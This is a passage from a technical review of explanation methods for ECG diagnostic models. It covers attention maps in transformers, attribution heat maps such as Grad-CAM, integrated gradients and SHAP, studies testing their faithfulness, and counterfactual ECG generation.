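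Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were informative by using them in a simpler network that judged each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the weights from the imitating network and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights were evidently larger for words that matter. They concluded that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one, and that its value depends on whether the user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

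The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that very different weights can accompany the same prediction, at least on some tasks, but they disagree about whether that disqualifies the weights as an explanation. The weights may still be adequate for a cardiologist who wants a hint about where to look on a trace. They are less useful to an engineer who suspects that the model relies on a shortcut, because a map that could have looked quite different without changing the answer is poor evidence of what the model used.

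Neither paper tested a transformer. A transformer has many attention layers, and information can reach the class token by many routes, so I expect its attention weights to be a less reliable guide to why it gave its answer than those of a single layer.

### Maps for a weak ventricle

Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, trained a transformer to detect an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less. They used ECGs from 10,142 patients in three US health systems and tested the model on 4,092 patients from three sites not used to develop it. It reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.853 for the best ensemble of convolutional networks trained on the same data. Its sensitivity was 81.2 percent and specificity was 81.0 percent.

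The model reads a window of two heartbeats at a time, cut into 30 tokens. Each token covers 100 milliseconds of all twelve leads together, so a map can show when something happened in the heartbeat but not in which lead. The researchers took the class token's attention from the last of three layers. They averaged it over four heads, over all of a patient's beats, over three separately trained models and finally over all the patients in each of four groups:

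| Group | Where the average attention fell |
|---|---|
| Weak ventricle, flagged | QRS complex, with some on the ST segment and T wave |
| Weak ventricle, missed | QRS complex, with little on the ST segment and T wave |
| No weak ventricle, flagged | Similar to the correctly flagged patients |
| No weak ventricle, not flagged | QRS complex, with little on the ST segment |

The QRS complex receives the most attention whether or not the model flags the patient, so a clinician who sees it highlighted cannot tell which answer the model gave or why. The map would look the same whether the model responded to the complex's width, height or shape. The weaker attention after the QRS complex differs between flagged and unflagged patients, so it may be more informative, but it also does not identify what the model found there.

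Averaging attention maps across heads or patients removes further information. If one head attends mainly to the QRS complex and another to the T wave, their average shows moderate attention to both and hides the difference between the heads. If the model used the T wave in a minority of patients, a map averaged across all patients might barely show it.

The way the researchers aligned the beats may also favour the QRS complex. Each window runs from one QRS peak to the second QRS peak after it, and they stretched all the maps to the same length before averaging. The QRS complexes at both ends therefore line up in nearly every patient, while the P and T waves vary in position with heart rate. Averaging would blur attention to those waves even if it were sharp in each patient.

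Ozek and colleagues state in their methods that their attention maps are exploratory and do not establish causes, and they warn against using them to interpret an individual patient's ECG. But their introduction claims that attention "reveals which ECG regions drive the prediction". Supporting that claim would require an experiment, such as removing the QRS complex and checking whether the prediction changes, and the study reports no such test.

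The study's comparison of patients' diagnoses is more useful than its attention maps because it gives cardiologists a specific idea to test. Among patients with a weak ventricle, 27 percent of those the model detected had a recorded conduction disorder, against 7 percent of those it missed. Among patients without a weak ventricle, 18 percent of those the model wrongly flagged had one, against 6 percent of the rest. The average QRS complex also looked broader in the flagged groups. These results suggest that slow conduction through the ventricles raises the model's score. However, the flagged patients also had higher rates of heart failure and atrial fibrillation, so the comparison cannot isolate conduction as the cause.

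### Are transformer maps finer?

In their 2023 paper on HeartBEiT, Vaid and colleagues argued that explanations of transformers are more granular than those of convolutional networks, which tend to merge the important areas into large patches, and that this could help clinicians adopt the models. Their maps come from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method also used for convolutional networks, and do not show attention weights.

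The main evidence is a set of example images for ST-elevation infarction. HeartBEiT's map highlights the ST segments, while the maps of three other models are more diffuse. The study reports no clinician ratings and did not test whether the highlighted areas affected the predictions.

Pretraining on ECGs is a better explanation for HeartBEiT's sharper map than its transformer architecture. ViT-B/16, one of the three models with diffuse maps, is also a transformer of the same size. HeartBEiT was pretrained on 8.5 million ECGs, while ViT-B/16 and the two convolutional networks were pretrained on ordinary photographs.

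All four models in the example had also been trained for this task on only 1 percent of the available data, about 174 ECGs, of which perhaps ten showed an infarction. HeartBEiT was the most accurate of the four under these conditions, and the others may have produced vague maps because they had not yet learned the sign. With all the training data, HeartBEiT and the convolutional networks were much closer in accuracy. A fair test of the claim would compare maps from equally accurate models with the same pretraining, and check their faithfulness as well as sharpness.

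### Training attention onto clinical signs

If a model doesn't attend to the parts of an ECG that cardiologists look at, developers can train it to do so. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes this approach for images, using human attention as the target. The obstacle for ECGs is that large collections give a diagnosis for the whole recording but don't mark the part of the trace that supports it.

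Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *IECG*, presented a way around this. Their software generates its own target maps, called pseudo-labels, in three steps:

1. A separate neural network finds the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves.
2. Fixed rules flag anything abnormal, such as a long PR interval. If a P wave is missing, the software marks the place where it should have been.
3. The software looks up the criteria for the patient's recorded diagnoses and keeps only the flagged regions that match. For first-degree atrioventricular block, it keeps a long PR interval and discards an unrelated ST change.

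The lookup in the third step accepted a match for only about 20 percent of the diagnostic classes in the researchers' training collection. When it accepts no match, the software uses words in the diagnosis itself. For example, "ischaemia" selects the ST segment and T wave.

During pretraining on more than 800,000 ECGs, Nguyen and colleagues penalised the model when its rollout map differed from the pseudo-label:

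$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{n} p_n \log\frac{p_n}{A_n}$$

Here $A_n$ is the rollout weight of token $n$ and $p_n$ is that token's share of the pseudo-label. If the software flags 50 tokens, each has a share of 0.02 and the rest have zero. The penalty grows when the model gives little weight to a flagged token. The model was also trained to match ECGs with their written reports and to generate those reports, so attention was only one of three training goals.

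The researchers tested the maps on 190 abnormal ECGs on which two cardiologists had marked the abnormal regions. An AUROC measured how well each map separated marked from unmarked points:

| Source of the map | AUROC against cardiologists' marks |
|---|---|
| Model without attention training | 0.613 |
| The rules alone, without the model | 0.701 |
| Model with attention training | 0.756 |

The trained model outperformed the rules used to train it, so it learned to do more than copy them. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the cardiologists' marks are incomplete. In one recording with both left bundle branch block and first-degree atrioventricular block, the cardiologists marked the wide QRS complexes but not the long PR intervals. The model highlighted both.

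Attention training barely changed the AUROC on the full PTB-XL collection, which was 0.921 without the training and 0.920 with it. The paper's supplement gives 0.924 without the training, but the drop would still be small.

These results show that the maps became more plausible. Nguyen and colleagues tested faithfulness in two ways. The insertion test adds the most highly ranked regions to an empty signal step by step, and a good map should restore the model's performance quickly. IECG had the best score of the nine models tested, 0.459. The deletion test removes the same regions from the full signal, and performance should collapse if the map is good. IECG had the worst score on this test, 0.332, where lower is better. TolerantECG, a model with similar accuracy, scored 0.228.

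So the highlighted regions contain useful information, but the model apparently performs better without them than its competitors do without theirs. That would fit a model that also uses evidence outside those regions. The scores need caution because the paper describes them as AUROCs, but all are below 0.5, the level of chance. The paper also doesn't report either test for the version without attention training, so the results don't show whether the training made the maps more or less faithful.

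Attention training might not help, because the penalty applies to the attention weights, whereas the prediction also depends on the values. In the two-token example, training could move even more weight to an approved token while the other token's large value still determined the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitating networks showed that training can change attention greatly while leaving predictions nearly the same. IECG's results are similar, with much better maps and almost unchanged accuracy. Attention training may have changed what the model uses, but the results would look similar if it had mainly changed the maps.

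For a hospital, that uncertainty matters most when a model has learned a shortcut, such as relying on the hum of the ambulance ECG machines. Attention training could move the map onto the ST segments while the model still relies on the hum, which would hide the problem.

IECG also produces a single map for all the diagnoses in a recording, so a clinician has to work out which highlight belongs to which diagnosis. Its pseudo-labels can only be made for diagnoses with known criteria. The software can measure the PR interval for first-degree atrioventricular block, but there is no rule it can apply for a weak ventricle.

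## Can attribution heat maps be relied on?

Attribution heat maps can suggest what to test next about an ECG model, but they are not reliable enough to show a clinician why it flagged a particular patient. An attribution method scores every point of the recording by its importance to one prediction, so unlike attention rollout, it can produce separate maps for atrial fibrillation and an old infarct. But the dozens of available methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, and the method that did best in one study of ECG models has often done poorly in another. Nearly all of these studies used convolutional networks, so they are only indirect evidence about transformers.

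### What each score measures

Most methods start from the gradient. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for one diagnosis and $x_i$ is the voltage in one lead at one moment, the gradient is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient at a point in the ECG measures how fast the model's score changes when the voltage there changes slightly. A saliency map plots the plain gradients, usually with the minus signs removed. It can miss decisive evidence. Suppose a model's score for infarction rises steadily with ST elevation, reaches 1 at 0.1 millivolts (mV) and stays there. For a patient with an elevation of 0.3 mV, a slight change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero, even though the elevation produced the whole score.

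Plain gradients also tend to vary sharply between neighbouring points. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients from many copies of the recording, each with different random noise added.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the voltage itself, giving $x_i g_i$. If a model only adds up weighted voltages, this is exactly what each voltage contributes to the score. For a neural network it is an approximation. The multiplication can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

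| Part of the trace | Voltage | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| R peak (the tip of the QRS complex) | 1.5 mV | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| ST shift | 0.1 mV | 2 | 0.20 |

The plain gradient gives the ST segment a score ten times higher than the R peak's, but gradient times input ranks the R peak first. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the model is much more sensitive to the ST segment per millivolt, while the R peak has fifteen times the voltage. A cardiologist who wants to know the reason for an infarction alert would probably rather see the ST segment highlighted, because healthy people have tall R peaks too.

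Integrated gradients compares the recording with a reference recording $x'$, called the baseline:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In practice, software blends the baseline into the patient's recording in perhaps 20 to 300 small steps, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the difference in voltage. These products add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two predictions. Averaging solves the problem of the flat score. Between a baseline of no ST elevation and an elevation of 0.3 mV, the gradient is 10 per millivolt for the first third of the way and zero after that. The average is 3.33 per millivolt, and multiplying by 0.3 mV gives the elevation its full credit of 1.

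The result depends on the baseline, though. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both are 0 in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If the baseline instead sets the first feature to 1, the second gets all the credit, even though the model and its prediction have not changed.

Software often uses a baseline of zeros. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, object that no physiological state matches this baseline, though a heart with no electrical activity comes closest. They instead used the person's own resting ECG, shifted in time so that its beats lined up with the recording, because misaligned beats would create differences unrelated to the heart's condition. They tested this on a convolutional network that recognised physical exertion from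 a wearable ECG, and the P and T waves received the highest scores. An emergency patient may have no earlier ECG to use as a baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the model's score backwards through the layers, as Chefer and colleagues did for transformers. The basic rule for passing relevance $R$ from the units $j$ of one layer to the units $i$ below is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{m} x_m w_{mj} + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

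$x_i$ is now the output of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back about 6 to the first and 2 to the second. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents huge values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Sarpong and Commey note that this rule gives the same result as gradient times input in some simple networks that have no added constants and whose units only replace negative values with zero.

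Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the voltages. If $A_{k,t}$ is the output of filter $k$ at position $t$, and the layer has $Z$ positions, the map is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{k,t}}, \qquad L_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,t}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is high if stronger output from filter $k$ would, on average, raise the diagnosis score. The map is the weighted sum of the filters' outputs, with negative totals set to zero, stretched to the length of the recording. The last layer usually has far fewer positions than the recording has voltage samples, so the map consists of broad patches.

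Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are $d$ pieces of the recording, which form a set $N$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the model's score $v$ when piece $i$ joins a group $S$ of other pieces. The fraction is the probability that exactly the pieces in $S$ come before $i$ when all the pieces are added in random order. Suppose a model's score for atrial fibrillation is 0.1 with no evidence, 0.5 with an irregular rhythm alone, 0.3 with missing P waves alone and 0.9 with both. The irregular rhythm adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The missing P waves add 0.2 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.3. The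 two values add up to 0.8, the total rise in the score.

An exact calculation for 20 pieces takes about a million runs of the model, and each additional piece doubles that number, so software has to approximate for 1,200 tokens. Shapley sampling uses a limited number of random orders, KernelSHAP fits a simple weighted model to the scores of partly masked recordings, and GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines.

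Each of these methods also needs a rule for what to put in place of a removed piece of the signal, which is awkward to choose for an ECG. If software replaces a P wave with a flat line, the model receives a sign of atrial fibrillation instead of simply losing information about the P wave.

The methods therefore answer different questions:

| Method | Question that its score answers |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | How fast would the prediction change if this voltage changed slightly? |
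| Gradient times input | How much does this voltage add, if the model responds in a straight line? |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from a reference recording comes from this voltage? |
| Relevance propagation | What share of the score reaches this point under a given rule for dividing it? |
| Grad-CAM | Where were the filters that favour this diagnosis most active? |
| Shapley values | How much does this piece add on average, over every order of adding the pieces? |

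Some disagreement between maps is therefore unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They argue that a heat map means little unless its makers also report the assumptions behind it, such as the baseline. A clinician who sees only a coloured trace cannot tell what the colours measure.

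### Four experiments on twelve methods

Arends and colleagues examined how twelve attribution methods behave on ECG models, using 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients in Utrecht. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 90 in total. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, so poor accuracy cannot explain poor maps. They kept 1,351 of the ECGs, from 250 patients, for testing and generated more than 1.5 million maps.

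The input to the networks was a median beat, a single representative heartbeat computed from the ten-second recording. This removes the variation between beats, which would have complicated the comparison. It also removes the irregular timing that defines atrial fibrillation, so the experiments did not test how well the methods explain rhythm disturbances.

**Agreement between methods.** The researchers compared the maps that different methods produced for the same network and ECG. Closely related methods could agree almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients. Correlations between families of methods were all low. Gradient times input did not correlate with the plain gradient, although it is just the gradient multiplied by the voltage.

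This result means that a developer who tries several methods has a wide range of maps to choose from and can publish the most convincing one. It does not show which methods are wrong, and Arends and colleagues did not treat it as a measure of correctness.

**Agreement across training runs.** They then compared maps that the same method produced for different networks trained on the same task and data. For most methods, the average correlation between maps was 0.41 to 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a modified gradient, was the least consistent at 0.29. Even for normal rhythm, the average over all methods was only 0.57.

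Maps can show low agreement even when the method is faithful, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts of the heartbeat. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* gives a possible example. When the researchers changed how they transferred a pretrained network to the atrial fibrillation task, the relevance in their example maps moved from the P wave and the stretch before it towards the R peaks. Cardiologists look at both in atrial fibrillation, so plausibility gives no basis for choosing between the maps.

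Whatever its cause, this variation makes it harder to learn new cardiology from a heat map. If a map for a weak ventricle highlights the T wave after one training run and the QRS complex after another, neither map alone is good evidence about the disease.

The researchers replaced the learned weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. If a heat map reflects what the network has learned, it should stop resembling the original map as the weights are replaced. For most methods, the correlation between the two maps fell to near zero. For the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (which suppresses negative values as it works backwards), it fell more slowly and never quite reached zero.

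Sarpong and Commey list the plain gradient and SmoothGrad as passing this kind of check, which other researchers developed on image classifiers, and guided backpropagation as failing it. The conflict arises partly because they count a method as passing if its maps change substantially, whereas Arends and colleagues looked for a fall to zero. Sarpong and Commey also stress that results depend on the architecture and the implementation, so a method that passes on photographs may not pass on ECGs.

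**Perturbation.** The last experiment tested whether the highlighted points mattered to the prediction. Software replaced the 1 percent of points with the highest scores by values interpolated from their neighbours, plus a little noise, and ran the network again. It repeated this until it had replaced 30 percent of the input. A larger fall in AUROC suggests that the method had found more influential points:

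| Method that chose the points | AUROC after replacing 30% of the input |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The networks did no better than chance after the software replaced all the regions that SmoothGrad ranked highest. They still worked well after it replaced the regions that Grad-CAM ranked highest, so they can't have depended much on those regions.

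SmoothGrad was therefore the most consistent method and the best at finding influential points, but it was also one of the three that partly failed the check with random weights. Both results could occur if the network's design makes it sensitive to some parts of the heartbeat before any training. For example, convolutional filters with random weights might still respond strongly to the steep slopes of the QRS complex. All ten networks for a diagnosis share the same design, so this would also make their maps more alike. Some of the similarity behind the 0.82 may then come from the architecture rather than from what the networks learned about the disease.

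The perturbation test may also favour SmoothGrad, because the test introduces noise and SmoothGrad measures how strongly the prediction reacts to small changes around a noisy recording. The test is good evidence that SmoothGrad finds the parts of a recording where noise easily changes the prediction, but these are not necessarily the parts on which the network based its diagnosis.

### When the right answer is known

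There is no ground truth for which points in the signal an ordinary diagnostic model used. Turbé (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, lists three weaknesses of earlier tests. Some depend on human judgment, others require retraining the model, and others hide parts of the signal, which produces inputs unlike any in the training data. One response, which Turbé also used, is to build artificial data whose informative features are known in advance.

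Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, applied a similar idea to real ECGs. They trained two convolutional networks to predict the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave in each lead. A network that predicts the height of the P wave in V1 should rely mainly on that wave, so a good map should highlight it.

Integrated gradients and relevance propagation gave the most weight to the R peak even when the task was to measure the P or T wave, and Grad-CAM showed a similar tendency. According to the paper's main text, only the plain gradient peaked at the correct wave in all six experiments, but according to a figure caption, all four methods favoured the QRS complex.

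Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that some relevance at the R peak could be genuine, because a network might use this prominent landmark to locate the P wave. But the R peak is unlikely to matter more than the P wave, which is what the network is measuring.

In their experiment, the maps also singled out the correct lead more clearly in the chest leads, especially V1 to V3, than in the limb leads. Only two of the six limb leads are independent, and the ECG machine calculates the other four from them. A model could take the same information from several leads, so a highlight in lead II on any map does not mean that the evidence was missing from leads I and III.

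Another comparison reached nearly the opposite verdict on Grad-CAM. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, trained an 18-layer convolutional network to detect premature beats in eight-second, single-lead recordings. The dataset labels every beat, so the researchers knew where each premature beat was. They scored eleven methods on how well the highlighted area overlapped with the abnormal beats, how often the highest point fell on one, and how much the prediction changed as they erased parts of the signal in order of importance:

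| Method | Overlap | Highest point on target | Effect of erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.888 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.885 |
| Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.346 |
| Random map | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.004 |

Grad-CAM came first on all three measures, but most of its lead comes from the overlap score. A map scores higher on overlap when it covers a whole beat, including the flat parts that carry little information, so Grad-CAM's broad patches do well. On the erasing test, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients scored almost the same.

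The difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict with the findings of Arends and colleagues. A coarse map can pick out one abnormal beat among eight or ten, but it is much less useful for showing which part of a single-beat input matters. A developer who reads only that Grad-CAM is the best method for ECGs could easily apply it to the wrong task.

Other studies have not resolved whether heat maps are reliable. Arends and colleagues report that *xECGArch*, a 2024 study that also used perturbation, often found poor results for Grad-CAM and related methods. They also cite Storås and colleagues, who found in 2024 that maps for predicted ECG intervals and wave heights varied substantially between methods and between tasks.

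### Maps that follow the tallest wave

Heat maps tend to highlight the R peak, possibly because several popular methods multiply by the voltage, or by its difference from a baseline, and the R peak is usually the tallest point on the trace. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distorts the maps. They applied 13 gradient-based methods to four convolutional networks, each trained on PTB-XL to detect one condition.

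Two cardiologists marked the part of the heartbeat where, according to the guidelines, the evidence for each diagnosis appears. For atrioventricular block this is the PR interval, and for ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, it is the ST segment. Both are close to the baseline of the trace. For right and left bundle branch block it is the QRS complex, which is tall. An attribution method that simply highlights the tall parts of the trace should therefore do well on the bundle branch blocks and badly on the other two conditions.

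The researchers aligned the heartbeats from correctly detected cases and added up the positive relevance at every point. They called the percentage that fell inside the marked region the coverage:

$$\text{Cov} = 100 \times \frac{\text{positive relevance inside the marked region}}{\text{all positive relevance}}$$

A map of random numbers would put 38.1 percent of its relevance on the ST segment just because the marked region takes up a large part of the beat. To allow for this, they rescaled the coverage so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 100 percent:

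$$\text{NCov} = \frac{\text{Cov} - \text{Cov}_{\text{random}}}{100 - \text{Cov}_{\text{random}}} \times 100$$

The adapted version of relevance propagation placed 63.8 percent on the ST segment, so its normalised score is $(63.8 - 38.1)/(100 - 38.1)$, or 41.5 percent. The ordinary version placed only 4.6 percent there, which gives −54 percent. Some of the other results were:

| Method | Ischaemia: relevance on the ST segment | Right bundle branch block: relevance on the QRS complex | Lowest normalised score over four conditions |
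|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation with SIGN | 63.8% | 87.0% | 41.5% |
| Gradient times input | 47.7% | 90.0% | 15.5% |
| Random map | 38.1% | 31.9% | 0% |
| SmoothGrad | 36.3% | 40.3% | −2.9% |
| Plain gradient | 32.8% | 68.1% | −8.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 29.0% | 96.2% | −14.6% |
| Relevance propagation | 4.6% | 97.0% | −54.0% |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. Ordinary relevance propagation looks excellent when tested only on bundle branch block, but in ischaemia it misses the ST segment almost completely. For integrated gradients, relevance had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the height of the trace.

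SIGN is a small correction that other researchers first proposed for images. It replaces the voltage in the formula with +1 or −1, depending on its sign, so a wave's height no longer raises its score. In the example with the 1.5 mV R peak, the peak would score 0.2 and the ST shift 2. All three methods with this correction stayed above chance on every condition.

However, wave height was not the only problem. The plain gradient does not favour tall waves, but it still fell below chance for ischaemia because it scattered relevance over the whole beat. Gradient times input does favour them, yet it stayed above chance throughout. Its result also differed greatly from that of ordinary relevance propagation, so simple networks, in which the two methods give the same result, are not a reliable basis for predicting how the methods behave in the networks tested here.

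SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were both slightly worse than a random map for ischaemia here, although SmoothGrad had found the most influential points in Arends and colleagues' study and the plain gradient had performed best in Wagner and colleagues' test.

### Why a textbook match is not enough

Gumpfer and colleagues state that coverage measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They compared the maps with guidelines and never altered the ECG or the network to see what the prediction depended on. If one of their networks detected ischaemia from inverted T waves, a faithful map would highlight the T waves and score low on coverage, while an unfaithful map that always marked the ST segment would score high.

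They argue that the comparison is still informative because all the methods explained the same four networks. If one version puts 4.6 percent of the relevance on the ST segment and another puts 63.8 percent there, the difference cannot come from the network. That is right, but it doesn't show which version is closer to what the network computed. The two formulas measure somewhat different things, so both could be correct.

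The study gives good reason to distrust a map that highlights the R peak for every disease, but weaker reason to trust a map with the SIGN correction. If developers choose an explanation method because its maps agree with the guidelines, they select for maps that look right, which could hide a shortcut in the model. Gumpfer and colleagues note that if every method highlighted a region outside the guidelines, their framework could not show whether the cause was a shortcut in the model or a bias that the methods share.

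The scoring also ignores which lead a highlight is in, so a highlight at the right moment counts even if the lead is uninformative. It covers only correct positive predictions, although clinicians would most want to know what went wrong in false alarms. It cannot be used for a weak ventricle, because that condition has no agreed ECG sign.

Perturbation tests do not need a guideline, but Gumpfer and colleagues avoided them because an ECG with pieces replaced may not look like any real patient's recording. A network can then fail because the recording is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone. Neither perturbation tests nor guideline-based tests are sufficient alone. A map that passed both would be more convincing, especially if it also changed when the network's weights did.

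### How often anyone checks

Most published ECG heat maps have probably not been tested this way, although none of the comparisons discussed here gives a percentage. Arends and colleagues write that researchers rarely evaluate attribution methods beyond small sets of illustrative examples. Gumpfer and colleagues conclude that most studies either omit a thorough evaluation or rely on subjective judgment of isolated cases. Wagner and colleagues write that earlier studies seldom explained their choice of method, which was most often Grad-CAM.

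Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2025) illustrate the usual approach in *ECG-XPLAIM*. They trained an accurate convolutional network for arrhythmias and conduction disorders, generated Grad-CAM maps for correct and incorrect predictions, and examined which waves the maps highlighted. They report that the maps revealed physiologically relevant segments. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* (2022) describes a similar inspection of individual and averaged maps for a network that reads ECG images, with a stated aim of finding out whether the network used clinically relevant information or spurious features of the data. Inspecting a map can show this only if the map faithfully reflects what the network used.

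*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) reports three separate measures of heat maps for a model that predicts a risk score related to the QT interval. The researchers perturbed the highlighted regions to test faithfulness, compared the maps with an approximate QT region, and checked whether small changes to the input altered the maps. The uncertainty about faithfulness grew considerably when they treated each participant, rather than each heartbeat, as one observation. Counting heartbeats separately can therefore make results from thousands of heartbeats from a few dozen people look much more certain than they are.

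The paper treats stability as a sign that an explanation reflects the model's behaviour and not noise. SmoothGrad's results in Utrecht are a reason for caution here, because a map can be stable partly for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

### What is missing for transformers

No published study appears to have repeated the four experiments of Arends and colleagues, or the guideline comparison of Gumpfer and colleagues, on an ECG transformer. Nguyen and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests when they evaluated IECG, but on maps made from attention. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) included a transformer alongside recurrent and convolutional networks, but it covered time series in general rather than ECG diagnosis.

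Developers use the methods on transformers anyway. Vaid and colleagues used them on HeartBEiT, and *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes Grad-CAM maps from the last self-attention block of its transformer. Grad-CAM relies on each position in the chosen layer still representing the same part of the input. This is roughly true in a convolutional network. By the last block of a transformer, however, a token at the T wave may contain mostly information from the QRS complex, and the map would still colour the T wave.

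Other findings are more likely to carry over to transformers. Tall waves get extra attribution because the formula multiplies by the voltage, whatever the model's architecture. A transformer's preprocessing could change the size of this effect, however. CSFM, for instance, rescales each lead first, so a baseline of zeros represents that lead's average voltage.

It is harder to predict how strongly the maps depend on the training run. Pretraining might make transformers' maps more consistent across runs if developers adapt the same pretrained model each time. The maps would then agree partly because the models shared a starting point, so a fair test would also have to repeat the pretraining, which takes a lot of computation.

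Work on images suggests that the test used to judge a heat map also needs to be chosen with care. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) gives an example in which software removed pixels step by step, starting with those a map ranked highest. Once 30 percent were gone, the transformer's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9, and removing more changed little. This happened whether the ranking came from relevance propagation, raw attention or random numbers. From that point on, the test could not distinguish a good map from a useless one. The paper proposes a different measure, which checks whether groups of pixels with higher scores also have more influence on the prediction. On average, a random map scores zero on this measure.

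An ECG transformer might be less affected by deletions. CSFM learned to reconstruct recordings from a quarter of their tokens, so it may easily tolerate losing 30 percent. The same training could also make deletion a fairer test than it is for a convolutional network. If software omits tokens instead of replacing them with a flat line, the input resembles the incomplete recordings the model processed millions of times in pretraining. This advantage might fade once developers adapt the model on complete recordings, and a study would need to check this.

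Wagner and colleagues' test would also need a small change, because CSFM's rescaling removes the absolute height of the waves. The model could still learn to measure the PR interval, and a faithful map of that prediction should highlight the starts of the P wave and the QRS complex.

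## Do counterfactuals, prototypes and models built to be interpretable explain more?

Counterfactuals and prototypes give a clinician something more specific than a heat map. A counterfactual shows the altered trace, and a prototype is a stored case that the model treats as similar to the patient's. Other models restrict their calculation so that at least the last step is simple enough to read. All of them still contain an opaque network, and making a calculation easier to follow can also make it less accurate. Nearly all the evidence again comes from convolutional networks.

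### Changing the trace until the answer changes

A counterfactual search starts from the patient's ECG, $x$, and looks for an altered version, $x'$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell\big(f(x'),\,y^{*}\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x') \qquad \text{where } x' \text{ is a possible ECG}$$

$f(x')$ is the model's probability for a diagnosis, and $y^{*}$ is the probability the user asks for. The first term, $\ell$, is large when the two are far apart. The distance $d$ measures how much of the trace has changed, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that change. Without the condition that $x'$ is a possible ECG, the search could succeed by adding a faint ripple, because a neural network's output may change after alterations too small for a person to notice.

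One way to keep the altered trace realistic is to produce it with a generator, a model trained on real recordings to turn a list of numbers into a realistic trace. Jang and Jo's software package *ExECG* (2026) does this with StyleGAN, a type of image generator. The search adjusts the list of numbers instead of the voltages, so it is limited to traces that the generator can produce.

In Jang and Jo's example, a convolutional network gave a recording a probability of 0.0005 for atrial fibrillation. The software drew an altered version that raised the probability to 0.7712. Its P waves were smaller and the intervals between beats were irregular, both textbook signs of atrial fibrillation. Four of the six heat-map methods that Jang and Jo tried on the same network highlighted the P-wave region. Heat maps cannot show irregular timing well, though, because timing is a relation between beats, not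 a property of any one point.

The altered trace also had irregular wave shapes and more variation between peaks, which Jang and Jo acknowledge are not directly attributable to atrial fibrillation. The model received all of these changes at once, so it may have responded only to the missing P waves or partly to these irregularities. A developer could find out by restoring one feature at a time and rerunning the model.

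The generator also limits what a counterfactual can reveal. If a model relies on electrical hum in recordings from ambulance ECG machines, but the generator never learned to reproduce that hum, no counterfactual it produces will show that the model relies on it.

*Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) describes a sensible way to test such a generator. Six of the eight models it explains predict simple quantities, such as the PR interval or the height of the T wave, so the correct change is known in advance. For example, a counterfactual meant to raise a model's estimate of the PR interval should have a longer PR interval. The other two models detect atrial fibrillation and estimate potassium in the blood. *CoFE* (2025) presents counterfactuals for the same two tasks and reports changes that agree with established clinical knowledge.

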